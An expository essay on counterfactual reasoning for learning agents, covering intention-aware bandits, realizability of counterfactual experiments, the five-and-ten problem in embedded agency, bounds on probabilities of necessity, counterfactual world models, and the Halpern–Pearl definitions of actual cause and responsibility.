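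Another reviewer asked how the method would perform if the intention were unrelated to the payouts. The theorem covers only the best rule, which an agent has to find by trial. With K options, the agent must learn about K² pairs of intended and executed actions. In the 2026 introduction, the guaranteed limit on the total shortfall after T rounds grows in proportion to K√(T log T), which is √K times the corresponding limit for an algorithm that ignores intentions. With ten options and uninformative intentions, an agent that takes its intentions into account could earn noticeably less than one that ignores them.

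### Which counterfactuals an agent can sample

Interrupting the gambler lets the casino experiment collect an intention to play M1 and the result of playing M2 from the same person in the same round. Many had thought no experiment could do this. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) had argued that no experiment can reproduce both a piece of evidence and an action that contradicts it, since nobody can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them.

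In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) worked out which distributions an agent can sample from through some sequence of physical actions. They call these distributions realizable. Their one physical constraint is that a unit, such as a patient or a trip, can go through each causal mechanism at most once. Giving a patient the antidote and starting again doesn't count as a second pass, because the first dose may have changed the patient.

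Within that limit, an experimenter can do more than override a decision. Suppose an auditor suspects that an automatic speeding camera penalizes red cars. The auditor can edit the colour in the footage, so that the software processes a red car that drove exactly as a blue one does. Repainting the cars themselves would also change how other drivers react to them, and so perhaps their speed. Raghavan and Bareinboim use the term counterfactual randomization for any step that, like this edit, sets the value that some of a variable's effects receive and leaves the variable's natural value in place for the rest.

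Their test for realizability assumes an experimenter who can do this for every link in the causal diagram. To apply the test, one lists everything that helps produce each outcome in question, along with the setting under which it must occur. Some experiment can sample the outcomes together unless the same variable appears under two different settings, which would require one mechanism to run twice.

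The test separates the two kinds of counterfactual for the boat. The boat can observe both its intention to push 3 and the distance it covers with push 5 on the same trip, by noting the intention and then pushing 5. It cannot observe the distances for both push 3 and push 5, because the water carries it only once. The what-if question can therefore be tested by experiment, but the hindsight question cannot, because it also requires the distance with push 3.

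Some combinations that sound equally impossible are realizable. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a college that uses one program to screen applications for admission and another to screen the same applications for a scholarship. The college wants to know how often a candidate would pass the first screening under a name that suggests one race and fail the second under a name that suggests another. Since the programs are separate mechanisms, the college can send each one a copy of the same application with a different name. This would not work if a single program first summarized the application for both, because the summary would need to contain both names.

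In a simulation of 1,000 pairs of screening models trained to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary interventions, nearly half still discriminated by more than the 5% threshold. Models trained on the counterfactual measure almost always stayed within that threshold. The result depends on the assumption that only the name reveals the candidate's race.

The same idea can improve on the casino rule. In another of their examples, a social media user wants to stay within a daily time limit. Each evening she chooses between a desktop computer and a phone, while the platform exploits her habits.

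| What the user does | Evenings within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follows her inclination | 65% |
| Picks a device at random | 70% |
| Notes her inclination and picks the best device given that | 75% |
| Also logs in on a random device to see which ads appear, then picks again | 80% |

The ads help because they are another clue to what the platform has detected. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no realizable strategy does better for bandit problems of this form, so the user doesn't need to search for more elaborate ones.

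A drawback of the framework is that the agent needs a causal diagram to know which experiments are possible and what they measure. Park and Lee make the related point that a mathematically well-defined counterfactual may not correspond to anything an agent can do. Their algorithms take a stated set of experimental abilities and discard redundant actions while keeping at least one of the best.

Realizable data can also help with counterfactuals that nobody can sample directly. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds every counterfactual such data identify, given the causal diagram but no assumptions about the form of the equations. Some important counterfactuals still cannot be identified, and for those the new data can only narrow the range of possible answers.

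### Does a program have hidden motives?

The casino example depends on gamblers not knowing what influences their choices. In their argument about agents that learn from their own experience, Schulte and Poupart assume that an artificial agent always knows this, because it is "transparent to itself".

The argument holds for the casino. A robot gambler that recorded its own state and the machine's lights could learn the win rate in each of the four rows and pick the better machine every time. It would win 45% of the time and would not need its inclination, which is a function of the two things it already records.

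Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee cite research in cognitive science suggesting that much human decision-making, by contrast, happens below awareness, and the casino's customers are modelled on that. Many artificial agents also seem opaque, since a large neural network can choose an action that neither people nor the network itself can explain.

But a choice can be inexplicable without being confounded. Schulte and Poupart's argument requires a record of everything that went into the choice, but not an understanding of how the agent combined it. If a network's action depends only on its recorded inputs and a random number, there is no hidden common cause, even if no one understands the calculation.

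The argument does fail when the part of a system that evaluates actions has less information than the part that proposes them, as happened with the autopilot that kept no record of the drift. A delivery robot, for example, might have a steering network that receives camera images and a separate module that estimates the value of each manoeuvre from position and speed alone. The steering network tends to brake on wet roads. The second module has no data on the weather, so a proposal to brake is evidence that the road is wet, and the module's estimate of the value of accelerating will be more accurate if it takes the proposal into account. Giving both modules the images would be better still, but proposals take less memory to store than images.

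A machine can't be built to have access to all of a person's reasons. In an example by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, an inventory system can reorder stock on its own or first look at what the store manager was about to order. The manager's decision reflects conditions that affect the reward but that the system can't observe. In their artificial numbers, the system gets an average reward of 0.9 per step by doing the opposite of what the manager intended and 0.1 by going along with it. A real manager would presumably be right more often, and then the intention would be worth following, again because it reflects conditions the system can't observe. The casino rule is most useful in cases like this, where one agent has the final say over another's inclination.

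All these methods assume that an intention always carries the same information about outcomes. A gambler who learns that switching pays may start to feel drawn to the other machine from the outset, and must then decide whether to switch back. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee answer that only the last intention before the interruption counts, however often the gambler's mind changed before then. This settles which intention to record, but the 45% came from people who didn't know about the scheme, so it may not apply to a gambler who does. An agent can address this by continuing to experiment on its own interrupted intentions and discarding old results when its way of deciding changes.

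### Five dollars or ten

The gambler's inclination is only partial evidence about the world. A program that can reason about its own code can get conclusive evidence about one part of the world, its own behavior. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use a simple choice to show what can go wrong. A program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible.

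A is the bill the agent takes, and U is the money it ends up with. The agent and the world are both programs, and the agent has access to both. The world program sets U to 5 if A = 5 and to 10 if A = 10. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

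This looks like a reasonable way to choose, but the agent takes the five. The culprit is the following statement, S:

*If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.*

1. Suppose that there is a proof of S, short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it, notes that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the five.
3. So A = 5 and U = 5, and the first half of S is true.
4. Since A = 5, the clause "if A = 10" is false. In ordinary logic an "if–then" statement with a false "if" clause counts as true, whatever follows the "then". The second half of S is therefore true as well.
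5. So if S has a proof, S is true. The reasoning up to here uses only the code of the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can carry it out.
6. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, applies to any proof system strong enough for arithmetic. If the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S.
7. So S does have a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.

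The statement that the ten is worth nothing is true only because the agent declines the ten, and the agent declines it only because of that statement. Every step is valid. The agent can also prove the sensible statement "if A = 10 then U = 10", which doesn't contradict the first because A is never 10.

The difficulty remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the ten is the probability that it takes the ten and gets $10, divided by the probability that it takes the ten. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

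It also doesn't help to read the "if" as Lewis did, as a claim about the most similar worlds where the agent takes the ten. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, points out that any action a deterministic robot doesn't take is logically impossible. The same program with the same input returns the same output in every world, and Lewis's theory counts every conditional about an impossible case as true.

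### Cutting, exploring or changing the whole algorithm

An agent using causal decision theory avoids this problem by intervening on its model of the world. To evaluate taking the ten, it replaces the code that produces A with A = 10, runs the rest of the model, and gets U = 10. Proofs about what the agent will do don't affect this result, because they are about the code it replaced.

The pizza story illustrates the difference. A customer sues a delivery robot that promised the shortest route and took an hour. The customer presents a simulation of the launch alone, with the pizza's initial velocity as a free input, in which another route takes 15 minutes. The robot replies that a proper simulation must include the robot, whose programming rules out the other route, and claims that this route would have taken six hours. The judge accepts the launch simulation. Other robots have tried simulating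 the whole station, but the simulated robot starts a simulation of its own, and so on until the memory runs out.

For most agents, cutting the link solves the problem. It is harder to know where to cut when the agent's reasoning affects the outcome by more than one route. Suppose two copies of a program are in separate rooms. Each can take $5 or $10, and each gets an extra $20 if the other copy takes the $5. An agent that intervenes only on its own action holds the other copy's choice fixed. Taking the $10 then earns it $5 more whatever the other copy does, so both copies take the $10 and get nothing extra. If the program took the $5 instead, each copy would get $25. Causal decision theorists can reply that neither copy controls the other, and that the set-up rewards a less rational kind of program. Decision theorists have disagreed for decades about whether this reply defends the causal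 theory or admits a fault in it.

Forcing the agent to explore is a more practical idea. If it randomly takes each bill at least 1% of the time, it can never prove that it won't take the ten, and all the conditional probabilities are defined. Experience will then correct any mistaken belief about the ten. A related proposal keeps the agent deterministic but has it take any action it proves it won't take, so a consistent proof system can never produce such a proof.

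One objection to exploration is that it can be dangerous. Taking the wrong bill once in a hundred times loses little money, but a boat near a waterfall should not try every heading. Exploration also measures the results of random actions, which can differ from those of deliberate ones. Suppose the two copies normally take the ten and each independently takes the five 1% of the time. When one copy takes the five, the other almost always takes the ten, so the five earns $5.20 on average and the ten $10.20. Neither copy will discover that each would earn $25 if both switched to the five. The casino's inspectors missed something similar, since letting a coin override inclinations never reveals what following or defying them is worth.

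Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third approach in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The agent considers what would happen if its algorithm had a different output everywhere that algorithm runs. With one program and two bills, this correctly gives $10 for the ten and $5 for the five. With two copies, both outputs change together, so the agent compares $25 with $10 and takes the five.

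But the output of a fixed algorithm on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. Supposing a different output means supposing a contradiction, and we then need to know which other mathematical facts change with it. The output of an exact copy should change too, but if the program in the other room is a later version that agrees with the first on most inputs, it is unclear whether its output should change. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of such suppositions. A structural causal model lists what to hold fixed for Goodman's match, but no one has an equivalent list for mathematical facts.

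## Asking in hindsight what another action would have done

Suppose an agent controlling a boat chose a push of 3, fell short, and now imagines a push of 5. It knows to hold fixed the equation for distance and the current on that trip, whereas a program reasoning about its own code doesn't know what to hold fixed. Nobody observed the current, so the agent has to infer it from how far the boat went.

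### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl names three steps for answering a question in hindsight: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the hidden factors from the outcome, and it is the only step the boat doesn't already take at the dock.

Suppose the boat stopped after 1 km. Since Y = A + U, the current must have been 1 − 3 = −2. With the same current and a push of 5, the boat would have travelled 3 km and still fallen short, so the gentle push was not to blame. If the boat stopped after 3 km, the current was 0 and a push of 5 would have taken it 5 km, so the choice of push did make the difference.

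If the boat observes only that it fell short, it can rule out the favourable current. That leaves currents of −2 and 0, which are equally likely. Push 5 would have succeeded in one of these two cases, so the probability that it would have worked is 1/2, down from 2/3 at the dock.

The 1/2 is an example of a probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, define this as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an action, given that both did occur. For the boat, the outcome is falling short and the action is pushing 3 instead of 5:

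PN = P(Y₅ ≥ 4 given A = 3 and Y < 4) = 1/2

### Why more trips don't settle the answer

These answers all depend on the equation Y = A + U. Suppose instead that, unknown to the boat, a push of 5 takes it through a different channel, where the water runs the opposite way. The distance is still 3 + U with a push of 3, but it is 5 − U with a push of 5.

| Current U | Push 3 | Push 5, same channel | Push 5, other channel |
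|---|---|---|---|
| −2 km | 1 km (fails) | 3 km (fails) | 7 km (succeeds) |
| 0 km | 3 km (fails) | 5 km (succeeds) | 5 km (succeeds) |
| +2 km | 5 km (succeeds) | 7 km (succeeds) | 3 km (fails) |

With either equation, push 5 takes the boat 3, 5 or 7 km with equal probability, so a boat that can't see the current or the channel would record the same results however many trips it made. But in the last column, push 5 succeeds on every trip where push 3 fails, so the probability of necessity is 1 instead of 1/2.

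The average of the hindsight answers can't distinguish the two equations either. Oberst and Sontag (2019) prove in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that the average over all observed episodes always equals the forward prediction. With the first equation, push 5 would have succeeded on all of the trips where push 3 succeeded and half of those where it failed, which gives (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. With the second, it would have succeeded on none of the trips where push 3 succeeded and all of those where it failed, and (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1) is also 2/3, so the coupling only affects which trips would have succeeded.

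### How far data narrow the range

The data do rule out some answers. Push 3 fails on 2/3 of trips and push 5 fails on 1/3. The share of trips where push 3 fails and push 5 would succeed is at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which occurs if push 5 fails only on trips where push 3 also fails. The share is at most 2/3, which occurs if push 5 would succeed on every trip where push 3 fails. Dividing both bounds by 2/3, the share of trips where push 3 fails, gives a probability of necessity between 1/2 and 1.

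Tian and Pearl prove the general result. If f₃ and f₅ are the failure rates with each push, and no confounder affects the choice of push, then

max(0, f₃ − f₅) / f₃ ≤ PN ≤ min(f₃, 1 − f₅) / f₃

They assign an unknown probability to each of the eight combinations of chosen push, result with push 3 and result with push 5. They then find the smallest and largest probability of necessity that fit the data. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no one can narrow them without further assumptions or data. The boat's two equations give the two ends of the range.

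The lower bound depends only on how many times more likely failure is with push 3 than with push 5. If failure is more than twice as likely with push 3, the probability of necessity must exceed 1/2. Courts have often used a doubling of risk as a test of legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative test, because the probability can exceed 1/2 even when the risk has not doubled.

Combining experiments with records of other people's choices can narrow the range further. The human pilots, who could see the current, pushed 5 on the 1/3 of trips when it was against them, and failed every time. The boat's own randomized trips in the same waters show that push 5 fails on 1/3 of all trips. The pilots' failures account for that entire third, so push 5 would have succeeded on every trip where they pushed 3. For a pilot who pushed 3 and fell short, the probability of necessity is therefore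 exactly 1, a result that doesn't require the equation for distance. This works because the pilots' choices were evidence about the current. The boat chose its push by coin toss, which gives no such evidence, so the probability for its own failed trips still ranges from 1/2 to 1.

More precise evidence about the outcome can widen the range of possible probabilities. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds to outcomes with several ordered levels, like the boat's distances. Given that the boat stopped at exactly 1 km with push 3, the data allow any probability from 0 to 1 that push 5 would have succeeded. This is because the trips on which push 5 fails could be exactly those that end at 1 km with push 3, or could include none of them. The same is true of trips that end at 3 km, and the data constrain only the average of the two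 probabilities.

Measuring more of the circumstances is a safer way to narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of the causal structure can rule out some couplings. Suppose a gauge at the dock detects adverse currents but can't distinguish still water from a favourable current. If Y = A + U, the boat finds by experiment that push 5 always fails when the gauge shows an adverse current and always succeeds otherwise. Half of the failed trips with push 3 had an adverse current, so the probability of necessity is 1/2.

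### Assumptions that supply the coupling

Without such measurements, a single answer requires an assumption about how the outcomes of different actions on the same trip are related. A common one is monotonicity, which for the boat means that any trip that would succeed with push 3 would also succeed with push 5. Tian and Pearl prove that the probability of necessity then equals its lower bound, 1/2. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone. Monotonicity fails if, for example, a hard push sometimes tangles the propeller in weed on a trip that a gentle push would have completed. Experiments combined with records can sometimes refute monotonicity, but they can't confirm it.

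Additive noise is the stronger assumption that the hidden factors add the same amount to the outcome whatever the action, as in Y = A + U. We can then answer the question for each trip by adding 2 km to the distance travelled. The answer will be wrong if a hidden factor changes the effect of the action. For example, a motor so worn that it delivers only half of any setting would take the boat 1.5 km with push 3 and 2.5 km with push 5, but adding 2 km to 1.5 km gives 3.5 km.

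Many outcomes, such as a patient's next condition, have more than two possible values and no natural order. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four states.

| State | Probability with treatment a | Probability with treatment b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A patient received treatment a and ended up in state 2. One way to simulate either treatment is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per state, each as long as that state's probability under the treatment, and then draw a random number from the interval. If the stretches run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, reusing this patient's number with treatment b leads to state 3. If states 3 and 4 swap places, the same number leads to state 4. Both simulations fit all possible data, but the first gives a strange answer, because state 3 is less likely under treatment b than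 under treatment a, while state 2 is equally likely under both.

Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the outcome can change from the observed state to another only if the new action multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. The patient would therefore have ended up in state 2 or state 4.

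To get probabilities for these, they assume a Gumbel-max model. Each state's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The state with the highest score occurs. The random numbers are the hidden factors, so to answer a hindsight question, one keeps them and replaces only the probabilities. In practice, one draws many sets of random numbers, keeps those that give the observed state the highest score, and recalculates the scores for the other treatment. In the example, the patient would have stayed in state 2 with probability 0.77 and moved to state 4 with probability 0.23.

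With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model also gives 1/2 for the boat's success or failure. But it treats outcomes as unordered labels, which makes it a bad choice for distances. Trips of 3 km and 5 km are each as likely with one push as with the other, so stability rules out a change from 3 to 5. According to the model, if a boat reached 3 km with push 3, the other push would have taken it 3 km with probability 3/4 and 7 km with probability 1/4.

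The assumptions can lead to the same answer about failed trips in general but different answers about particular ones. The table gives the probability that push 5 would have succeeded after push 3 fell short.

| Assumption | Only the failure is known | Stopped at 1 km | Stopped at 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Additive noise | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
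| Gumbel-max, applied to distances | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Current reversed with push 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish their mechanism from others with the same forward predictions. They propose it mainly for finding cases that an expert should review. They trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after removing blood glucose and diabetes from the records. Standard methods rated the new policy above the simulated doctors' policy, although it was worse.

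The average over counterfactual episodes was just as optimistic, because it used the same faulty forward model. But the method also picked out the 10% of episodes in which the patient died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy. In one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor reviewing the full chart would notice this immediately.

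### Counterfactual world models

An agent that learns a world model from experience faces the same problem. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates it with another boat, which chooses a heading while an unseen current pushes it. After the trip, the observed outcome reveals something about the current, but an ordinary world model still gives its average prediction for any alternative heading.

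A generative model, which produces varied outcomes from random noise, can answer a hindsight question by finding the noise that reproduces the observed outcome and reusing it with another action. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that training on ordinary experience can't make this method reliable. Suppose a model of the two pushes draws one of three noise labels and turns it into a distance. We can reassign the labels for push 5 alone, so that the label that gives 1 km with push 3 gives 7 km instead of 3 km with push 5. Every predicted frequency stays the same, so no test of the model's predictions can show which labelling is right.

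The theorem covers any relabelling of the noise that preserves its distribution, and every environment has noise to relabel unless it is deterministic. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) reach the same conclusion in *WhatIf* for robots that handle objects. They add that ordinary data determine the average benefit of switching actions but not the probability that switching does harm.

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes to get around this by correcting the observed outcome. If y is the outcome after action a, and μ gives the world model's average prediction for each action, the estimate for another action a′ is

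ŷ(a′) = y + μ(a′) − μ(a)

The average predictions for the two pushes are 3 and 5 km, so a boat that stopped at 1 km would have reached 1 + 5 − 3 = 3 km with push 5. The calculation needs only two predictions from the existing model and no estimate of the current.

The formula is exact when switching actions changes the outcome by the same amount in every event, and it is the only rule that is exact in all such cases. Otherwise, its average squared error equals the variance of that change across events. *Counterfactual World Models* divides this error by that of a perfect forward predictor that ignores the observed outcome, and the correction helps if the ratio is below 1. In the two-channel case, switching to push 5 changes the distance by 6, 2 or −2 km, depending on the current, and the ratio is 4, so predicting 5 km every time would be much better.

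We can expect small ratios in many systems for a physical reason. When a motor and a current exert separate forces on a boat, each can change the other's effect only by first bringing the boat to a position or speed at which the other force acts differently. Over a short step of duration h, the separate effects grow in proportion to h and their interaction in proportion to h². The ratio therefore shrinks as h², so halving a short step cuts it to about a quarter. *Counterfactual World Models* also proves that no other method with the same information can guarantee a faster rate.

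This argument requires several conditions:

- The recorded actions depended only on information that the model also has, plus independent randomness. The pilots' logs fail this condition.
- The records include actions like the alternative in question.
- The disturbance adds a force of its own instead of scaling the action.
- The step is short and involves no collision or motor limit.
- The model's inputs contain whatever determines the response to an action, such as the boat's speed.
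- The outcome is measured in quantities to which the action and the disturbance make separate contributions.

Simulations with exact forward predictions show what happens when some of these conditions fail.

| Case | Error ratio |
|---|---|
| Boat in a current with eddies 5 boat lengths across | 0.08 |
| Boat in a current with eddies 1.25 boat lengths across | 0.49 |
| Pushed block that the gripper may or may not touch | above 1 |
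| Underwater vehicle, outcome measured as the cosine of its pitch | 1.67 |
| Robot hand with a fault that scales every command | 2.01 |
| Boat in a uniform current, outcome measured in raw pixels | 2.13 |

The cosine fails because it is the same whether the vehicle tilts up or down. In raw pixels, the correction leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it. Rank preservation, another assumption that *Counterfactual World Models* lists, might suit a worn actuator better. Under this assumption, an event among the worst third of outcomes for one action would also be among the worst third for another. For contacts, Yang and colleagues propose a model that infers properties such as mass and friction from what happened, then predicts which objects would touch under the alternative action.

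The main experiments used camera images of simulated robots with hidden faults, such as a miscalibrated servo. In four environments (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a container of liquid), ordinary world models explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes, and the same models with the correction explained 86–96%. A predictor with perfect knowledge of the simulator but no access to the outcome explained only about 50%. When the experimenters gave the models outcomes from other events, the figure fell to 6% or lower, so the improvement came from using the event's own outcome. In a fifth environment, with an underwater vehicle, reaching 90–94% took sixteen times as much data.

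These figures come from applying the correction to physical quantities such as joint angles, which require some labelled examples to extract from the images. Without the labels, the correction still explained 73–94% in the first four environments.

In a test of hindsight planning, the agent had to find the command that would have reached a goal in the event it had just experienced. The corrected models succeeded in 35–69% of events. A planner given the simulator but not the outcome succeeded in 14–23%, and one also given the hidden disturbance always succeeded.

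The correction helped with later steps only if the disturbance persisted. With a lasting fault, success over three consecutive steps rose from 4–25% to 11–51%. When the disturbance was new at each step, success changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, carrying the correction forward lowered success by 4–15 points, because the agent was compensating for its own prediction errors as if they were facts about the world.

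The evidence is strong for the kind of system the method was designed for, but it comes entirely from simulations, mostly of single steps. An agent also cannot calculate the error ratio from ordinary records, because it needs the outcomes of two actions under the same disturbance. To get them, it needs a simulator or a disturbance that lasts long enough to try both actions. Ordinary records can still reveal some problems. For example, if outcomes spread out more after larger commands, a fault may be scaling the action. But records would not reveal the boat's second channel, where the spread is the same for both pushes.

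### Whether there is a fact to find

The current on the failed trip was real, even though nobody saw it. Philip Dawid doubts that such a hidden fact always exists. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) points out that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or test the assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid and Stephen Senn have since applied the argument to decisions about medical treatment.

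*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) traces the dispute between Dawid and Pearl to one step in Pearl's method, which attaches a hidden label to each event. This step can make any model that involves chance deterministic. A trip would have one of four labels: it succeeds with either push, fails with either, succeeds only with push 3, or succeeds only with push 5. Pearl assumes these labels represent real circumstances, and his method is uncontroversial when they do. Dawid objects that the labels often correspond to nothing in the world, in which case he considers counterfactuals meaningless.

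Suppose, for example, that a boat's model includes every circumstance that affects a trip, and that even with all of these known, push 3 succeeds with probability 1/3 and push 5 with probability 2/3. If a trip with push 3 fails, no fact about that trip determines whether push 5 would have succeeded.

Beckers argues that a model in broader terms can leave outcomes to chance even if the world is deterministic in its finest details, so appealing to that determinism isn't enough to defend Pearl. Inflation and civil war, for example, can be causes, but nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as instances of them. There may be no further real variable that would make such a model deterministic. One could try to choose better variables, but Beckers notes that no one has given an independent criterion for which variables are good enough.

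Beckers agrees with Dawid about the labels but keeps counterfactuals. In a model that contains every real cause, a variable keeps its actual value if its causes would have been the same, and otherwise gets a new draw with its ordinary forward probabilities. This fits the friend's remark about the refused bet, since refusing doesn't affect the coin. But the push does affect the distance, so with a different push the irreducibly random boat's distance gets a new draw, and push 5 would have succeeded with probability 2/3.

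Beckers treats the outcomes under different actions as independent. The probability that push 3 fails and push 5 succeeds is then 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Dividing by the 2/3 chance that push 3 fails gives a 2/3 probability that push 5 would have succeeded, given that push 3 failed. Any other answer would require the two outcomes to be connected, and a complete model contains nothing that could connect them. Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern (2024) independently developed an equivalent theory. Dawid had briefly suggested in 2000 that outcomes should be independent if a model included every relevant circumstance.

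The choice of coupling can greatly change the probability. Beckers discusses an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil (2025), in which someone playing Russian roulette can spin and fire a gun with six chambers or one with seven, each loaded with a single bullet. Suppose the player chose six chambers and died. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the player would have survived with the other gun with probability 6/7. Under monotonicity, where the seven-chamber gun kills only people whom the six-chamber gun would also have killed, the probability is 1/7. Independence seems right here, since where one cylinder stops is no evidence of where the other would have stopped.

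It is wrong for the boat with a real current. If the boat leaves the current out of its model and treats the variation between trips as pure chance, it will conclude that push 5 would have saved a failed trip with probability 2/3. Once it includes the current, Beckers's method and Pearl's both give 1/2. Beckers accepts that it is often hard to know whether a model is complete, and considers the method most useful for systems people have built, such as computer programs. An agent can show that a model is incomplete by finding a new measurement that predicts the outcome, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the remaining variation is chance.

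## Saying which event caused an outcome, and who is responsible

The boat falls short more often with a push of 3 than with a push of 5. This general effect doesn't show that the gentler push caused any particular failure. Philosophers use the term "actual cause" for an event that caused the outcome on a particular occasion. Courts look for actual causes when they award damages, and engineers look for them when they decide what to repair.

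An event usually counts as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. This but-for test is a hindsight counterfactual, and the probability that an event passes it is called the probability of necessity. The gentle push passes for the trip that stopped after 3 km. It fails for the trip that stopped after 1 km, because the boat would have fallen short with push 5 too. The adverse current also fails for the 1 km trip if the alternative is still water, because push 3 would then have taken the boat only 3 km. The 1 km trip would have succeeded with both changes, but not with either one alone.

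### Where the but-for test breaks down

Suppose two hikers each drop a lit match in a dry forest at the same moment, and either match alone would have burned the forest down. If we take away one match, the other still starts the fire, so neither match counts as a cause under the but-for test. Philosophers call cases like this overdetermination.

Preemption is a different problem. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but it fails the test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

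Describing the outcome more precisely makes Suzy's throw count as a cause, but it also makes almost everything else that happened nearby count as one. Without her throw, the bottle would not have shattered at that exact instant, and the same is true of a breeze that slowed her rock by a millisecond.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 that uses structural causal models, and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the simplified version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

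1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can change the event, while holding some set of other variables at the values they actually had, so that the outcome no longer occurs. The set may be empty, in which case this is the but-for test.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the second condition by itself.

To apply this to the bottle, we need a model with five variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether Suzy's rock hits, whether Billy's rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. In fact, Billy's rock didn't hit. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, the bottle shatters whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

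In the forest example, neither match is a cause by itself, because the forest still burns if we take away one match and keep the other at its actual value. Taking away both matches prevents the fire, so the pair is the cause and each match is part of it. Under the 2005 version, each match is a cause by itself, because we can set the other match, within limits, to a value it didn't have.

These verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. Leaving out the two variables that represent whose rock hits leaves a model in which the bottle shatters if either child throws. This model has the same form as the one for the forest, and Billy's throw becomes part of the cause.

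In a harder case, which goes back to Eric Hiddleston (2005), an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim drinks it and survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, and both are true. This is the same structure as the forest fire, with survival in place of the fire. The definition therefore makes the antidote part of the cause of the survival, although there was no poison for it to counteract.

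We can get the expected answer by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. It actually neutralized none, and if we hold that fixed and add poison, the victim dies. The assassin's restraint is now a cause by itself, and the antidote no longer counts as one. But the definition doesn't require the modeller to add this variable. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock instead suggest testing causes only in situations at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoned coffee is less normal, so we can't use that situation to show that the antidote mattered. This works, but it makes causation depend on what people consider normal.

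Even the values a variable can take may change which events count as causes. Suppose the boat's model includes the current as a variable that can only be adverse or still. The gentle push is then part of the cause of the 1 km trip. If the model also allows a favourable current, changing the current alone would have saved the trip, so the current is a cause by itself and the push is no longer part of a cause.

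### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A yes-or-no definition can't distinguish a voter in a landslide from one who decides a close election. Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a measure that can. If k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. For one voter's choice to be decisive, five others must switch sides, making the vote 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter bears a responsibility of 1/6. In an actual 6–5 vote, each of the six voters who chose the winner is already decisive and bears a responsibility of 1. An event that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

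These degrees need not add up to 1. They total 11/6 in the unanimous vote and 6 in the close one. The measure also counts every changed vote equally, whether the voter would need a slight hesitation or a complete change of character to vote differently.

Blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the agent's average responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. An agent could escape blame through careless ignorance, so blame can also be calculated from what the agent ought to have known.

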